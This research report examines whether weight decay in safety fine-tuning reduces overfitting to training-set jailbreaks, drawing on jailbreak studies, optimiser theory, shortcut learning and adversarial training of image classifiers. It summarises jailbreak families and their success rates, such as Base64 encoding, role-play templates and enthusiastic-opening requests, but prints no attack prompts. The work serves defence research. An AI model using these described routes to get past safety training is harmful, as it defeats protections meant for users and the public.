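# Overfitting of safety fine-tuning to its training attacks: weight decay and held-out attack tests

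## Safety fine-tuning, jailbreaks and two kinds of overfitting

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Pretraining doesn't teach it to refuse a request for help with a crime. Developers add this later through safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on a much smaller set of examples to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Users then find wordings that get past the refusals, developers add those wordings to the training data, and the model learns to refuse them too.

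After safety fine-tuning, it is often unclear whether the model recognises harm however someone phrases it or only in the phrasings it saw in training. A model has overfitted if it does well on its training examples for reasons that fail elsewhere, and a regulariser is anything added to training to discourage that. Weight decay, which shrinks the trained weights slightly towards zero at every step, is among the most common regularisers. This report is about whether weight decay keeps safety fine-tuning from overfitting to the attacks in the training set. Finding out requires testing on held-out attacks, which played no part in training or in any tuning decision.

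### Training examples, templates and attack families

The basic training example is a harmful request paired with a refusal. Most recipes add ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the whole objective as a weighted sum:

L = α · L(harmful requests, refusals) + (1 − α) · L(harmless requests, helpful answers)

Each L measures how far the model is from producing the desired response, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. At α = 1 the model trains only on refusals. The harmless part is meant to limit over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests, often because they look like attacks.

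Real training sets usually contain attacks as well as plain requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models on the safety data from Tülu 3, an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining. That data includes jailbreaks collected from real use. It also contains some prompts from the standard safety benchmarks, so the researchers had to drop those prompts from their tests.

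A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model do what its developers trained it to refuse. In the more exact definition from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the attacker starts from a prompt P that the model would refuse, submits an altered prompt P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The alteration is often a template, which is fixed wording that fits around any request. Chang and colleagues took 1,212 such prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Each prompt puts one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 templates. Because the same templates and requests recur across prompts, the researchers could estimate for each model how strong each template was and, separately, how hard each request was to refuse.

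An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work the same way. Kumari's newspaper guide *Explained* (November 2026) describes several: role-play, disguise through coded language or translation, conversations that move gradually towards the harmful goal, long runs of invented examples in which an assistant complies, and crafted strings of characters. The boundaries between families are partly a matter of taste. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides template attacks alone into patterns based on output style, persona and disguise. A claim that a defence works on "unseen families" therefore depends on how narrowly the families are defined.

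### The 2023 account of why safety training fails

The idea that safety training covers too little ground goes back mainly to *Jailbroken*, which proposed two failure modes.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these objectives conflict, for instance by asking the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, but a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation of such an opening.

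Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does. A model may learn an obscure encoding from web text and follow instructions written in it, even though no safety example used that encoding. It then answers harmful requests in that encoding as if it had never had safety training.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including a few controls, on leading models of early 2023, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Small changes to the attacks supported the explanation by competing objectives. Asking for an enthusiastic opening worked on 22% of requests against OpenAI's GPT-4, and asking for a plain greeting instead reduced this to 6%. Rules that forbade the usual words of refusal worked on 25%, while reversed versions of those rules worked on none. The evidence for mismatched generalisation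 came from comparing models. Requests in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits, succeeded against GPT-4 34% of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, so the vulnerability came with the ability to read the encoding.

The results for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 bear most directly on overfitting. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Of four role-play templates from a jailbreak-sharing site, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of requests, while three of the four worked on GPT-4 at least half the time. Yet a combination of encoding and style instructions worked on Claude for 84% of requests, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Claude also refused a harmless question when it was placed inside two of the four role-play templates, which would be expected if the model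 had learned to recognize the templates. This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single harmless question and the researchers could not inspect Claude's training data.

Xue and colleagues found a similar effect with the wording of requests, in models they trained themselves. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping everything else, then tested an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 on the rewrites. The model refused 3.63% of them before safety fine-tuning and 100% after training on refusals alone. The 100% could just mean that a model trained only on refusals refuses everything. But when harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in training, the model still refused 71.37% of the rewrites, and the rate fell to 45.38% as further paraphrasing took them away from the original wording. The model had learned to refuse in response to harmless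 parts of the training requests.

Only mismatched generalisation is overfitting in the usual sense. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training objective itself, and one of their examples suggests that regularisation can contribute to the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training, often includes a regulariser that penalises moving too far from the original model. They argue that this penalty forces a trade-off between safety and behaviour learned in pretraining, which attackers can exploit.

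Later work has kept the two categories and made the overfitting claim more specific. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) built attacks on both principles and tested them against models fine-tuned by three different methods, of which ordinary supervised fine-tuning was the easiest to break. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the 2023 scheme, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as "prone to overfitting to training-time patterns". Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report the broadest figures in *aiXamine*, which covers more than 120 models. In the jailbreak tests, a model's best and worst categories differed by 47 points on average, compared with 13.6 points in tests of unusual writing styles. They call this pattern "behavioral overfitting".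 The gap is consistent with overfitting, but some kinds of attack may simply be stronger than others, which would produce a gap even in a model that had not overfitted.

Experiments that control the training data are better evidence, but their results conflict. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a model trained to refuse three kinds of unfinished prompt. Most of the other kinds then worked better on it than before, and the paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns. It also suggests that breaking off to refuse goes against the pretrained habit of continuing a text coherently, an explanation closer to competing objectives. The defence in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns to select and rescale certain attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between words. Trained on plain harmful requests without jailbreaks, it rejected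 96.44% of attacks on average, almost the same as the 96.58% it reached when three attack families were included in training. Poor transfer is therefore not inevitable. A method that can only adjust existing components may have less room to memorise templates than ordinary fine-tuning, though the comparison does not isolate that cause.

### Attack success rate and the two gaps

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer. It depends heavily on how one counts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, one attack on Claude Sonnet 4 had an ASR of 11.93% when a single try counted and 44% when the attacker could use the maximum number of tries. Xue and colleagues count any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which includes muddled, useless answers. Wei and colleagues read the responses and label unclear ones separately. ASRs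 are comparable only when the counting is the same, and even then they count a rude joke the same as a working cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which Kumari describes.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful requests inside a set of role-play templates and then runs three tests. The figures are invented.

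| Test prompts | Requests | Attack family | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training prompts themselves | seen | seen | 2% |
| New requests in the same templates | new | seen | 5% |
| New requests in a new family, such as translation | new | unseen | 45% |

The request gap is how much worse the defence does on new requests when the attacks stay the same, which is 5 − 2 = 3 points. The transfer gap is how much worse it does on unseen attack families than on seen ones, with new requests for both, which is 45 − 5 = 40 points.

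A developer who follows the ordinary practice of validating on a random tenth of the prompts will see the 5% ASR but not the 45%, because the validation prompts use the same templates as the training prompts. Published evaluations can have the same problem. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training on jailbroken versions of 100 HarmBench requests and testing on 100 different requests in the same format. This measures the request gap well but doesn't measure the transfer gap. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used a mix of seen and unseen jailbreaks, but a single average over such a mix is hard to interpret. With equal shares, the model in the example above would average 25%, although its ASR is 5% on seen attacks and 45% on unseen ones.

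Part of a large transfer gap may also exist because the new attack family is more effective against any model. Interpreting the 45% therefore requires the same model's ASR on translation attacks before safety fine-tuning. A baseline of 90% would mean the training halved the ASR, while a baseline of 45% would mean it had no effect on those attacks.

A transfer gap measured on one model may be partly due to chance in that model's pretraining. Chang and colleagues compared models that had the same pretraining data and the same safety data but different random seeds in pretraining. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its counterpart in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the seed of the later training changed.

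### Where weight decay comes in

Weight decay was designed to reduce something like the request gap. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) gives the standard view that too little may allow overfitting, while too much makes the weights so small that the network fits even the training data badly. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between validation loss and training loss in language-model pretraining shrank steadily with higher weight decay. Validation data here means more material of the same kind as the training data.

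The safety question is mostly about the transfer gap, where the case for weight decay is weaker. The rule "refuse anything inside this template" gives the right answer on every harmful training prompt and every harmful validation prompt built the same way, so neither set provides a reason to abandon it. Weight decay could still help if recognising harm took smaller weights than recognising a few dozen templates, but it could hurt if the templates were easier to learn.

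Other techniques discussed alongside weight decay raise the same problem. Early stopping ends training when performance on validation data stops improving, so it can only respond to failures that the validation data contains. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent jailbreaks by training small models on a larger model's responses. Validation loss levelled off or began to rise after two passes through the data, so that looked like the right place to stop. But jailbreaks succeeded more often than before training, and other training lengths between one and five passes gave similar increases or more invalid answers. The researchers had used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them, but LoRA was not the cause, because the increase remained when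 they trained all the weights.

Adversarial training instead changes the data by training the model on attacks generated against it as it learns. These examples are fresh, but only of the kinds the generator produces. Adversarial training can also overfit. Researchers have studied this problem longest in image classifiers, where *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that weight decay alone reduced the overfitting somewhat, but less than early stopping did.

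For language models, no published study appears to vary weight decay during safety fine-tuning and then report results on unseen attack families. Han and colleagues come closest. They pretrained models of up to about 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 20,000 general instructions plus between 300 and 2,000 safety examples. They report that pretraining with weight decay above the usual 0.1 improved results after fine-tuning, on the safety task as well as the others. But their safety test used 100 plainly harmful prompts with no jailbreak families to compare, so it cannot be used to measure a transfer gap. They also varied weight decay during fine-tuning, at 0, 0.1 and 1.0, in an experiment with 216 fine-tuned models, but they trained all of these on mathematical and scientific reasoning.

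## What theory predicts weight decay will do

Developers usually train large language models with an optimiser called AdamW, and the effect of weight decay on a safety fine-tune depends on how AdamW applies it. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, write the change to a single weight w at each step as:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The learning rate η sets the step size, and λ sets the strength of the decay. The gradient is the direction in which the training loss rises fastest. AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients, m̂, and of their squares, v̂. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Each update first multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ), whatever the training examples contain, and then takes the gradient step. PyTorch's *AdamW* sets λ to 0.01 by default, while *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value in language-model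 training.

The definition of λ varies. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW with a decay that is not multiplied by the learning rate, so in its notation a λ of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at every step.

### Three penalties that share a name

Many papers treat weight decay as an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that weight decay and the L2 penalty are equivalent for plain gradient descent, once λ is rescaled by the learning rate, but not for Adam, the optimiser that AdamW modifies. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the part from the penalty, by √v̂, a running measure of the gradient's size, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less. If one weight typically has gradients 100 times as large as another weight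 of the same size, the penalty shrinks it about 100 times less per step. AdamW shrinks both by the same proportion. In safety fine-tuning with Adam, the L2 penalty would therefore be weakest on the weights that get the largest gradients from the safety examples.

A different penalty, (λ/2)·‖w − w₀‖², discourages distance from the starting weights w₀. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) proposed it for fine-tuning image classifiers, on the grounds that pretrained weights contain information worth keeping, and found that it worked better than ordinary weight decay. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, report that λ is hard to set well, because a large value keeps every layer too close to w₀ to fit the new data and a small value has too little effect. They apply the penalty only to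 layers where the direction that lowers the loss points back toward w₀.

Full fine-tuning with AdamW decays all the weights towards zero, so it erodes what the model learned in pretraining along with anything it has just learned about refusal. LoRA behaves differently. Its addition to the original weight matrix W₀ is the product of two small trained matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + ABᵀ

Tian and colleagues point out that ordinary weight decay on a LoRA fine-tune pulls the model back towards the original, because the weights W return to their original values W₀ if the LoRA matrices A and B decay to zero. Two experiments with a reported weight decay of 0.1 may therefore test quite different things if one uses LoRA and the other fine-tunes all the weights.

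### A thousand steps of decay

If we ignore gradient updates, weight decay at a constant learning rate η leaves a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of each weight after T steps. In LoRA, decay applies to each factor, and *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) shows that their product is therefore multiplied by (1 − ηλ)² at each step. The learning rates below are plausible for the two kinds of fine-tuning.

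| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shrinkage over 1,000 steps | 0.1% of each weight | 2% of each factor, about 4% of their product |
| λ needed to halve the weights (for LoRA, the product) in 1,000 steps | about 69 | about 1.7 |
| 1/(ηλ) | 1,000,000 steps | 50,000 steps |

A learning rate that falls steadily to zero, as in many schedules, would roughly halve the shrinkage. In one step, AdamW's gradient update can move a weight by about η, whereas decay moves it by ηλ|w|. For a weight of 0.02 and a λ of 0.1, decay moves the weight one five-hundredth as far.

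Wang and Aitchison give a way to interpret the last row of the table by showing that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates, over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. In image classifiers and a small language model, the best value of this timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same as the dataset grew. Suppose a safety fine-tune makes three passes in 1,000 steps. With full fine-tuning at λ = 0.1, the timescale is about 3,000 passes, so nothing the model learned from the safety data has time to fade. Shortening the timescale to the length of the run would require a λ of 100. Decay alone would then shrink the pretrained weights to 37% of their size, which would probably ruin the model.

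At ordinary settings, weight decay changes full fine-tuning very little, so a developer who sees no difference between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 has learned very little about regularisation. With LoRA, a developer can try much larger values, such as λ = 2 or 5, because the decay doesn't shrink the pretrained weights.

*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) gives a more exact theory for LoRA. It uses the known result that an L2 penalty on the two factors has the same minimum as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, as long as the factors are large enough to represent that product. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. This penalty tends to set most of them to zero, and the number that remain is the rank. On a sentence sentiment classification task, the rank of the best solution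 fell from 749 without decay to 107 at a decay strength of λ = 0.001, 5 at 0.005 and 1 at 0.1.

These figures describe the minimum of the penalised loss, which a short AdamW run may not reach. A preference for low rank also doesn't obviously favour recognising harm. A rank-one addition can implement a rule such as "if this pattern is present, push towards refusal", and the pattern could be a template as easily as harm. Kim and colleagues also show that when LoRA training misses the best solution, it ends in one with high rank and large weights, which would be easy to notice. A template detector could be the best solution on the training data, so it would not stand out in this way.

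### Circuit efficiency

The best-developed argument for weight decay comes from *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). In grokking, a network gets every training example right but fails on new ones, then generalises to them after much more training.

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. One memorises the training examples and the other has learned the general rule. Both give correct answers in training, but larger weights can still lower the loss by making those answers more confident. Weight decay shrinks the weights. The circuit that needs a smaller weight norm to reach a given confidence, which they call the more efficient one, lowers the loss more per unit of weight and loses less to decay, so over time it displaces the other. Grokking occurs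 when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because a memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a general rule already covers it and needs no extra weight. Below some critical dataset size, memorising takes less weight than the rule, and above that size it takes more. This size depends only on how much weight the two circuits need relative to each other, so the theory predicts that it won't change with the strength of the decay, provided there is some.

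They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113. To measure how much weight norm memorising requires, they also trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to learn. The norm needed for a given confidence rose with the number of examples in these networks, but stayed flat in networks that had learned to add. They then took networks with perfect test accuracy and trained them further on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, the networks lost the rule and test accuracy fell almost to zero. The curves of test accuracy against the size of that part were nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay.

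That experiment, called ungrokking, is a reason to doubt that more weight decay would fix a safety fine-tune, which also continues the training of a capable model on a small, narrow dataset. If the analogy holds and training runs long enough, preserving a general notion of harm would require changing the data, not just raising λ, whenever the model can fit the dataset another way with a smaller weight norm.

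The analogy is imperfect because a template detector, unlike a memorising circuit, works on every new request placed in the same template. It therefore needs no more weight norm for 10,000 requests than for 100, though the norm it needs should grow with the number of different templates. The theory gives a reason to expect decay to reduce the request gap. For the transfer gap, there is reason to expect this only if the general circuit needs less weight norm than the template detectors. In a simple simulation by Varma and colleagues, a general circuit that needed more weight norm than the memorising circuit never grew.

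### When the template is the cheaper cue

A two-weight model shows what determines the effect of weight decay. Suppose the model's score for a prompt is w₁ times the strength of its signs of a template plus w₂ times the strength of its signs of harm, with no constant term. The model should refuse when the score is at least 1.

Suppose a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak template has template strength 3 and harm strength 1, since fixed wording is easy to detect. Training the model to refuse it requires 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on template and harm. Weight decay favours the smallest-norm weights that satisfy this, which are (0.3, 0.1). The wrapped request then scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so the model refuses it. The same request without the template scores only 0.1, which is below the refusal threshold of 1.

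The weights (0, 1) would also pass training, and they respond only to harm. But their squared norm is 1, compared with 0.1 for the others, so weight decay penalizes them more.

Adding more harmful requests in the same template doesn't change the smallest weights, because each imposes the same condition. Ordinary harmless chat doesn't help either, because a prompt with neither template nor harm scores 0 whatever the weights are. Harmless prompts in the same template do help. They have template strength 3 and harm strength 0 and must score 0 or less, so w₁ can't be positive. The smallest weights then become (0, 1), so the added data, rather than weight decay, removes the shortcut.

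Plain harmful requests in the training set would have had the same effect, and real training sets usually include them. But many jailbreaks disguise the request as well as wrapping it in a template. If the disguise reduces the harm strength of the wrapped prompts to 0.2, training on these and on plain requests gives weights of about (0.27, 1). The model then refuses plain harmful requests and the jailbreaks it was trained on. However, an equally disguised request in an unfamiliar template scores 0.2 and is not refused, while a harmless question in the familiar template scores 0.8, close to refusal. Adding harmless prompts in the template would again fix this, but the smallest weights that fit the data would then be (0, 5), with a squared norm of 25, more than twenty times the previous 1.07.

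Weight decay looks more useful when the training set contains many templates. Suppose the earlier undisguised case has k templates, each with its own strength and weight. The smallest-norm solution gives every template a weight of 3/(k + 9) and harm a weight of k/(k + 9). A harmful request in a new template then scores k/(k + 9), because the model has no weight for that template. The score is 0.1 with one training template, 0.5 with nine and 0.91 with 91. With many templates, relying on one weight for harm gives a smaller norm than relying on dozens of weights for templates. Varma and colleagues make the same argument about examples instead of templates. The argument fails if the templates share a feature, such as length or a theatrical tone, because a single weight can then detect them all. The score for an attack without that feature drops back to 0.1.

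The starting point matters too. Suppose the original model has weights (0, 0.8), so that it recognises harm but falls slightly short of refusing. If training includes only wrapped harmful requests, decay towards zero still ends at (0.3, 0.1) if it runs to completion, and the score of a plain harmful request falls from 0.8 to 0.1. A penalty on distance from the original weights gives (0.06, 0.82), which preserves the model's recognition of harm. This favours LoRA with decay, or the distance penalty, over decay towards zero, although most of the change still goes to the template weight.

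*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind for a less artificial case. The data had one feature that always gave the right answer, a second that was ten times larger in scale but right only 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on test data in which the larger feature was usually wrong. The model had relied on the larger feature for most of the training examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Adding an L2 penalty did not prevent this.

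Adding a handful of harmless prompts in the same template may therefore not be enough, because a model with millions of adjustable weights could memorise them. Puli and colleagues prove their result for cases where the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, with further conditions on the scale of the shortcut and the number of noise features.

Their work also shows that when a linear model can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the smallest-norm solution even without weight decay, so decay is not the origin of the preference. Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss instead, so that it penalises answers that are too confident as well as answers that are not confident enough. In their linear setting, any solution equally confident on every training example must ignore the shortcut.

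Small norm cannot fully explain shortcuts, however. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) finds that the preference for shortcuts persists after controlling for this effect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, and reports that nonlinear and deeper networks are more biased towards the easy features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a case where the true rule requires combining two inputs and the shortcut is a simple linear rule. It finds that the shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible. A safety dataset in which every templated prompt is harmful comes close to that condition, with the template as the simple cue and the request's meaning as the complicated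 one.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, take the opposite view on norm, arguing that decay gradually moves networks from high-norm shortcuts to low-norm general solutions. Their own image experiments don't fit this very well. They trained on photographs with coloured borders that usually matched the label, then tested on photographs without borders. When the border matched the label 95% of the time, test accuracy was 58–69% under the weakest decay, 55–58% under moderate decay and 26–44% under the strongest. Changing how often the border matched had a larger effect than changing the decay. With λ fixed at 0.1, accuracy fell from 78% to 10% (chance for ten classes) when the match rate rose from 50% to 100%. The paper also contradicts itself on whether shortcuts have the larger or smaller norm, so its measurements are more useful than its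 theory.

### Decay as a change in training dynamics

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption behind everything so far, that decay matters because it makes the final weights small. They write in the abstract of *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, but soften this to "seldom" in the conclusion.

The evidence from image classifiers compares networks trained with the same λ but different learning rates, all lowered to the same small value at the end. The networks finished with equal training loss and equal norm, but those that started with a large learning rate had lower test error. If small weights were what helped, all the networks should have done equally well.

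D'Angelo and colleagues propose another mechanism. Training on small random batches makes each gradient noisy, and the noise shrinks as the loss approaches zero. Decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the loss above zero and so maintains the noise. They conjecture that the noise then acts as a penalty on how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its weights. The strength of this effect depends on the product ηλ. The best value was about 0.005 on one set of small photographs, while full fine-tuning at η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1 gives a product 5,000 times smaller. This comparison is rough because the optimiser and the network were different.

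In language-model pretraining, by contrast, training and validation loss were almost equal even without decay, because the model sees most text only once. Decay still lowered the final loss of a 124-million-parameter model. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the weight norm (η/‖w‖). It rises when the norm falls because the same step then turns the weights further. When they trained a model without decay on a schedule that matched the effective learning rate of the decayed runs, it reproduced their loss curves. At lower numerical precision, the curves no longer matched because training without decay became unstable.

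Studies of grokking disagree in much the same way. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks grokked on modular arithmetic without decay, while their norm kept rising. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that grokking can occur without decay, and they suggest that gradient descent has a bias similar to decay's, which decay adds to. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) held the norm fixed and still got fast, reliable generalisation, which points to the effective learning rate as the cause. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, for a given network, task and λ, grokking occurred at nearly the same norm. At λ = 3 this norm stayed at about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to reach it changed sevenfold.

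Norm probably matters in these small arithmetic tasks, though not as the only cause. This only weakly supports applying the efficiency account to safety fine-tuning, where a large model starts with many overlapping skills. Varma and colleagues themselves note that their sharp transitions depend on having two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between.

### Predictions for unseen attacks

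If the circuit efficiency theory is right, the effect of weight decay on unseen attacks depends on which solution fits the training set with the smallest weights. With a few templates that always contain harmful requests, decay should leave the transfer gap unchanged or widen it. With many unrelated templates, or enough harmless prompts inside each one, decay should narrow the gap. Increasing the decay coefficient λ should mostly make these effects appear sooner, but a very large λ would stop the model from fitting the data.

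The account based on training dynamics gives no particular reason to expect weight decay to favour harm over templates. D'Angelo and colleagues measured error on test data of the same kind as the training data, so their results bear on the request gap more than on the transfer gap. Their account suggests that if weight decay did improve results on unseen attacks, a different learning rate could produce much the same improvement without it.

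Both accounts predict that weight decay will have almost no effect in a short full fine-tune at ordinary settings. It shrinks the weights by 0.1%, which is too little to change which solution training favors, and raises the effective learning rate by the same 0.1%. Decay has far more time to act in pretraining, where Han and colleagues found a benefit.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by using LoRA with a λ of 1 or more and varying the number of unrelated templates while keeping the number of prompts fixed. Circuit efficiency predicts that weight decay will help more on unseen attack families as the number of templates increases. Runs without decay at several learning rates would show whether decay was needed for that improvement.

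## Weight decay in image classifiers trained against attacks

Most controlled experiments on weight decay and adversarial training use image classifiers. The attacker makes a small change to a photograph's pixels, called a perturbation, so that the classifier mislabels it. The photograph corresponds to the harmful request in a jailbreak, and the type of perturbation corresponds to the attack family.

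Adversarial training fits the classifier to images altered in this way. Rice, Wong and Kolter write the objective in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* as a min-max problem:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its correct label, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, and ℓ the loss. The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation. A common choice of Δ is the L∞ limit of 8/255, under which no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An L2 limit restricts the overall size of the change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

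Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution by starting from a random perturbation, taking about ten small steps that raise the loss, and returning to Δ after any step that leaves it.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on test images when training runs longer, which ordinary classifiers rarely do. They measured robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the classifier gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which came halfway through 200 passes over the data. It then rose to 51.4%, even as the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets and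 under both kinds of limit on the attacks.

| Dataset | L∞: lowest error | L∞: final error | L2: lowest error | L2: final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

In the L∞ experiment on CIFAR-10, the robust error rose while the clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so testing on clean images would not have revealed the problem.

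Early stopping worked well. A smaller network had 46.9% robust error when 1,000 training images were set aside for validation and used to decide when to stop, compared with 46.7% at its best point in training. Early stopping also let plain PGD training match newer methods that researchers had considered clear improvements.

Rice and colleagues then tried other remedies on the smaller network, training to the end each time. They swept the L2 weight decay penalty λ from 0.0005 to 5. Their default was already 0.0005, so the sweep tested only whether more decay than usual would help. The paper gives the best final error as 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in an appendix, and is also inconsistent about which λ produced it, but both figures are well above 46.9%. Large penalties removed the overfitting, in that training and test error matched, but only by raising both. Two methods that alter the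 training images, cutout and mixup, ended with errors of 48.8% and 49.1%.

Combining early stopping with a stronger penalty on the weights gave an error rate of 46.4%, hardly better than early stopping alone. The only combination that clearly helped was early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by another classifier, and it lowered the error rate to 40.2%.

### Smaller penalties and an adaptive rule

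The 2020 sweep did not cover weight decay penalties below 0.0005. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) noted that published defences used penalties of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, often without comment, and compared the three on CIFAR-10. It used the best checkpoint of each run, so all three settings benefited from early stopping. AutoAttack is a stronger suite of four attacks under the same L∞ limit.

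| Penalty λ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Increasing weight decay fivefold raised accuracy under PGD by about seven points and barely changed accuracy on clean images. Rice and colleagues had earlier found little to gain from extra decay, partly because their baseline already had enough of it. Pang and colleagues also showed that some published comparisons between defences partly reflected differences in weight decay. Raising the weight decay of TRADES, a well-known defence, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved its accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3 to 4 points.

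Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani went further in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*. They first tried 17 fixed penalties between 0.00005 and 0.005. Even the best for CIFAR-10, 0.00089, still showed some robust overfitting. Their explanation is that no fixed λ can keep the two parts of the objective in balance as the gradients change during training. They therefore recalculated λ at every step t:

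λₜ = c · ‖∇wₜ‖ / ‖wₜ‖

where ‖∇wₜ‖ is the size of the gradient of the classification loss, ‖wₜ‖ is the size of the weights, and c is a constant chosen by the developer. With c = 0.022, the pull of decay on the weights is always about 2.2% as strong as the pull of the gradient. If the gradient doubles while the weights stay the same size, the penalty doubles too. A short moving average smooths λ between steps.

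Ghiasi and colleagues tuned both kinds of decay and used early stopping for both, holding out a tenth of the training images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.19% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10, from 22.53% to 27.15% on CIFAR-100, and from 16.73% to 19.74% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy also rose on all three datasets. So although weight decay is a poor substitute for early stopping, a well-chosen form of it can add several points of accuracy when used with early stopping.

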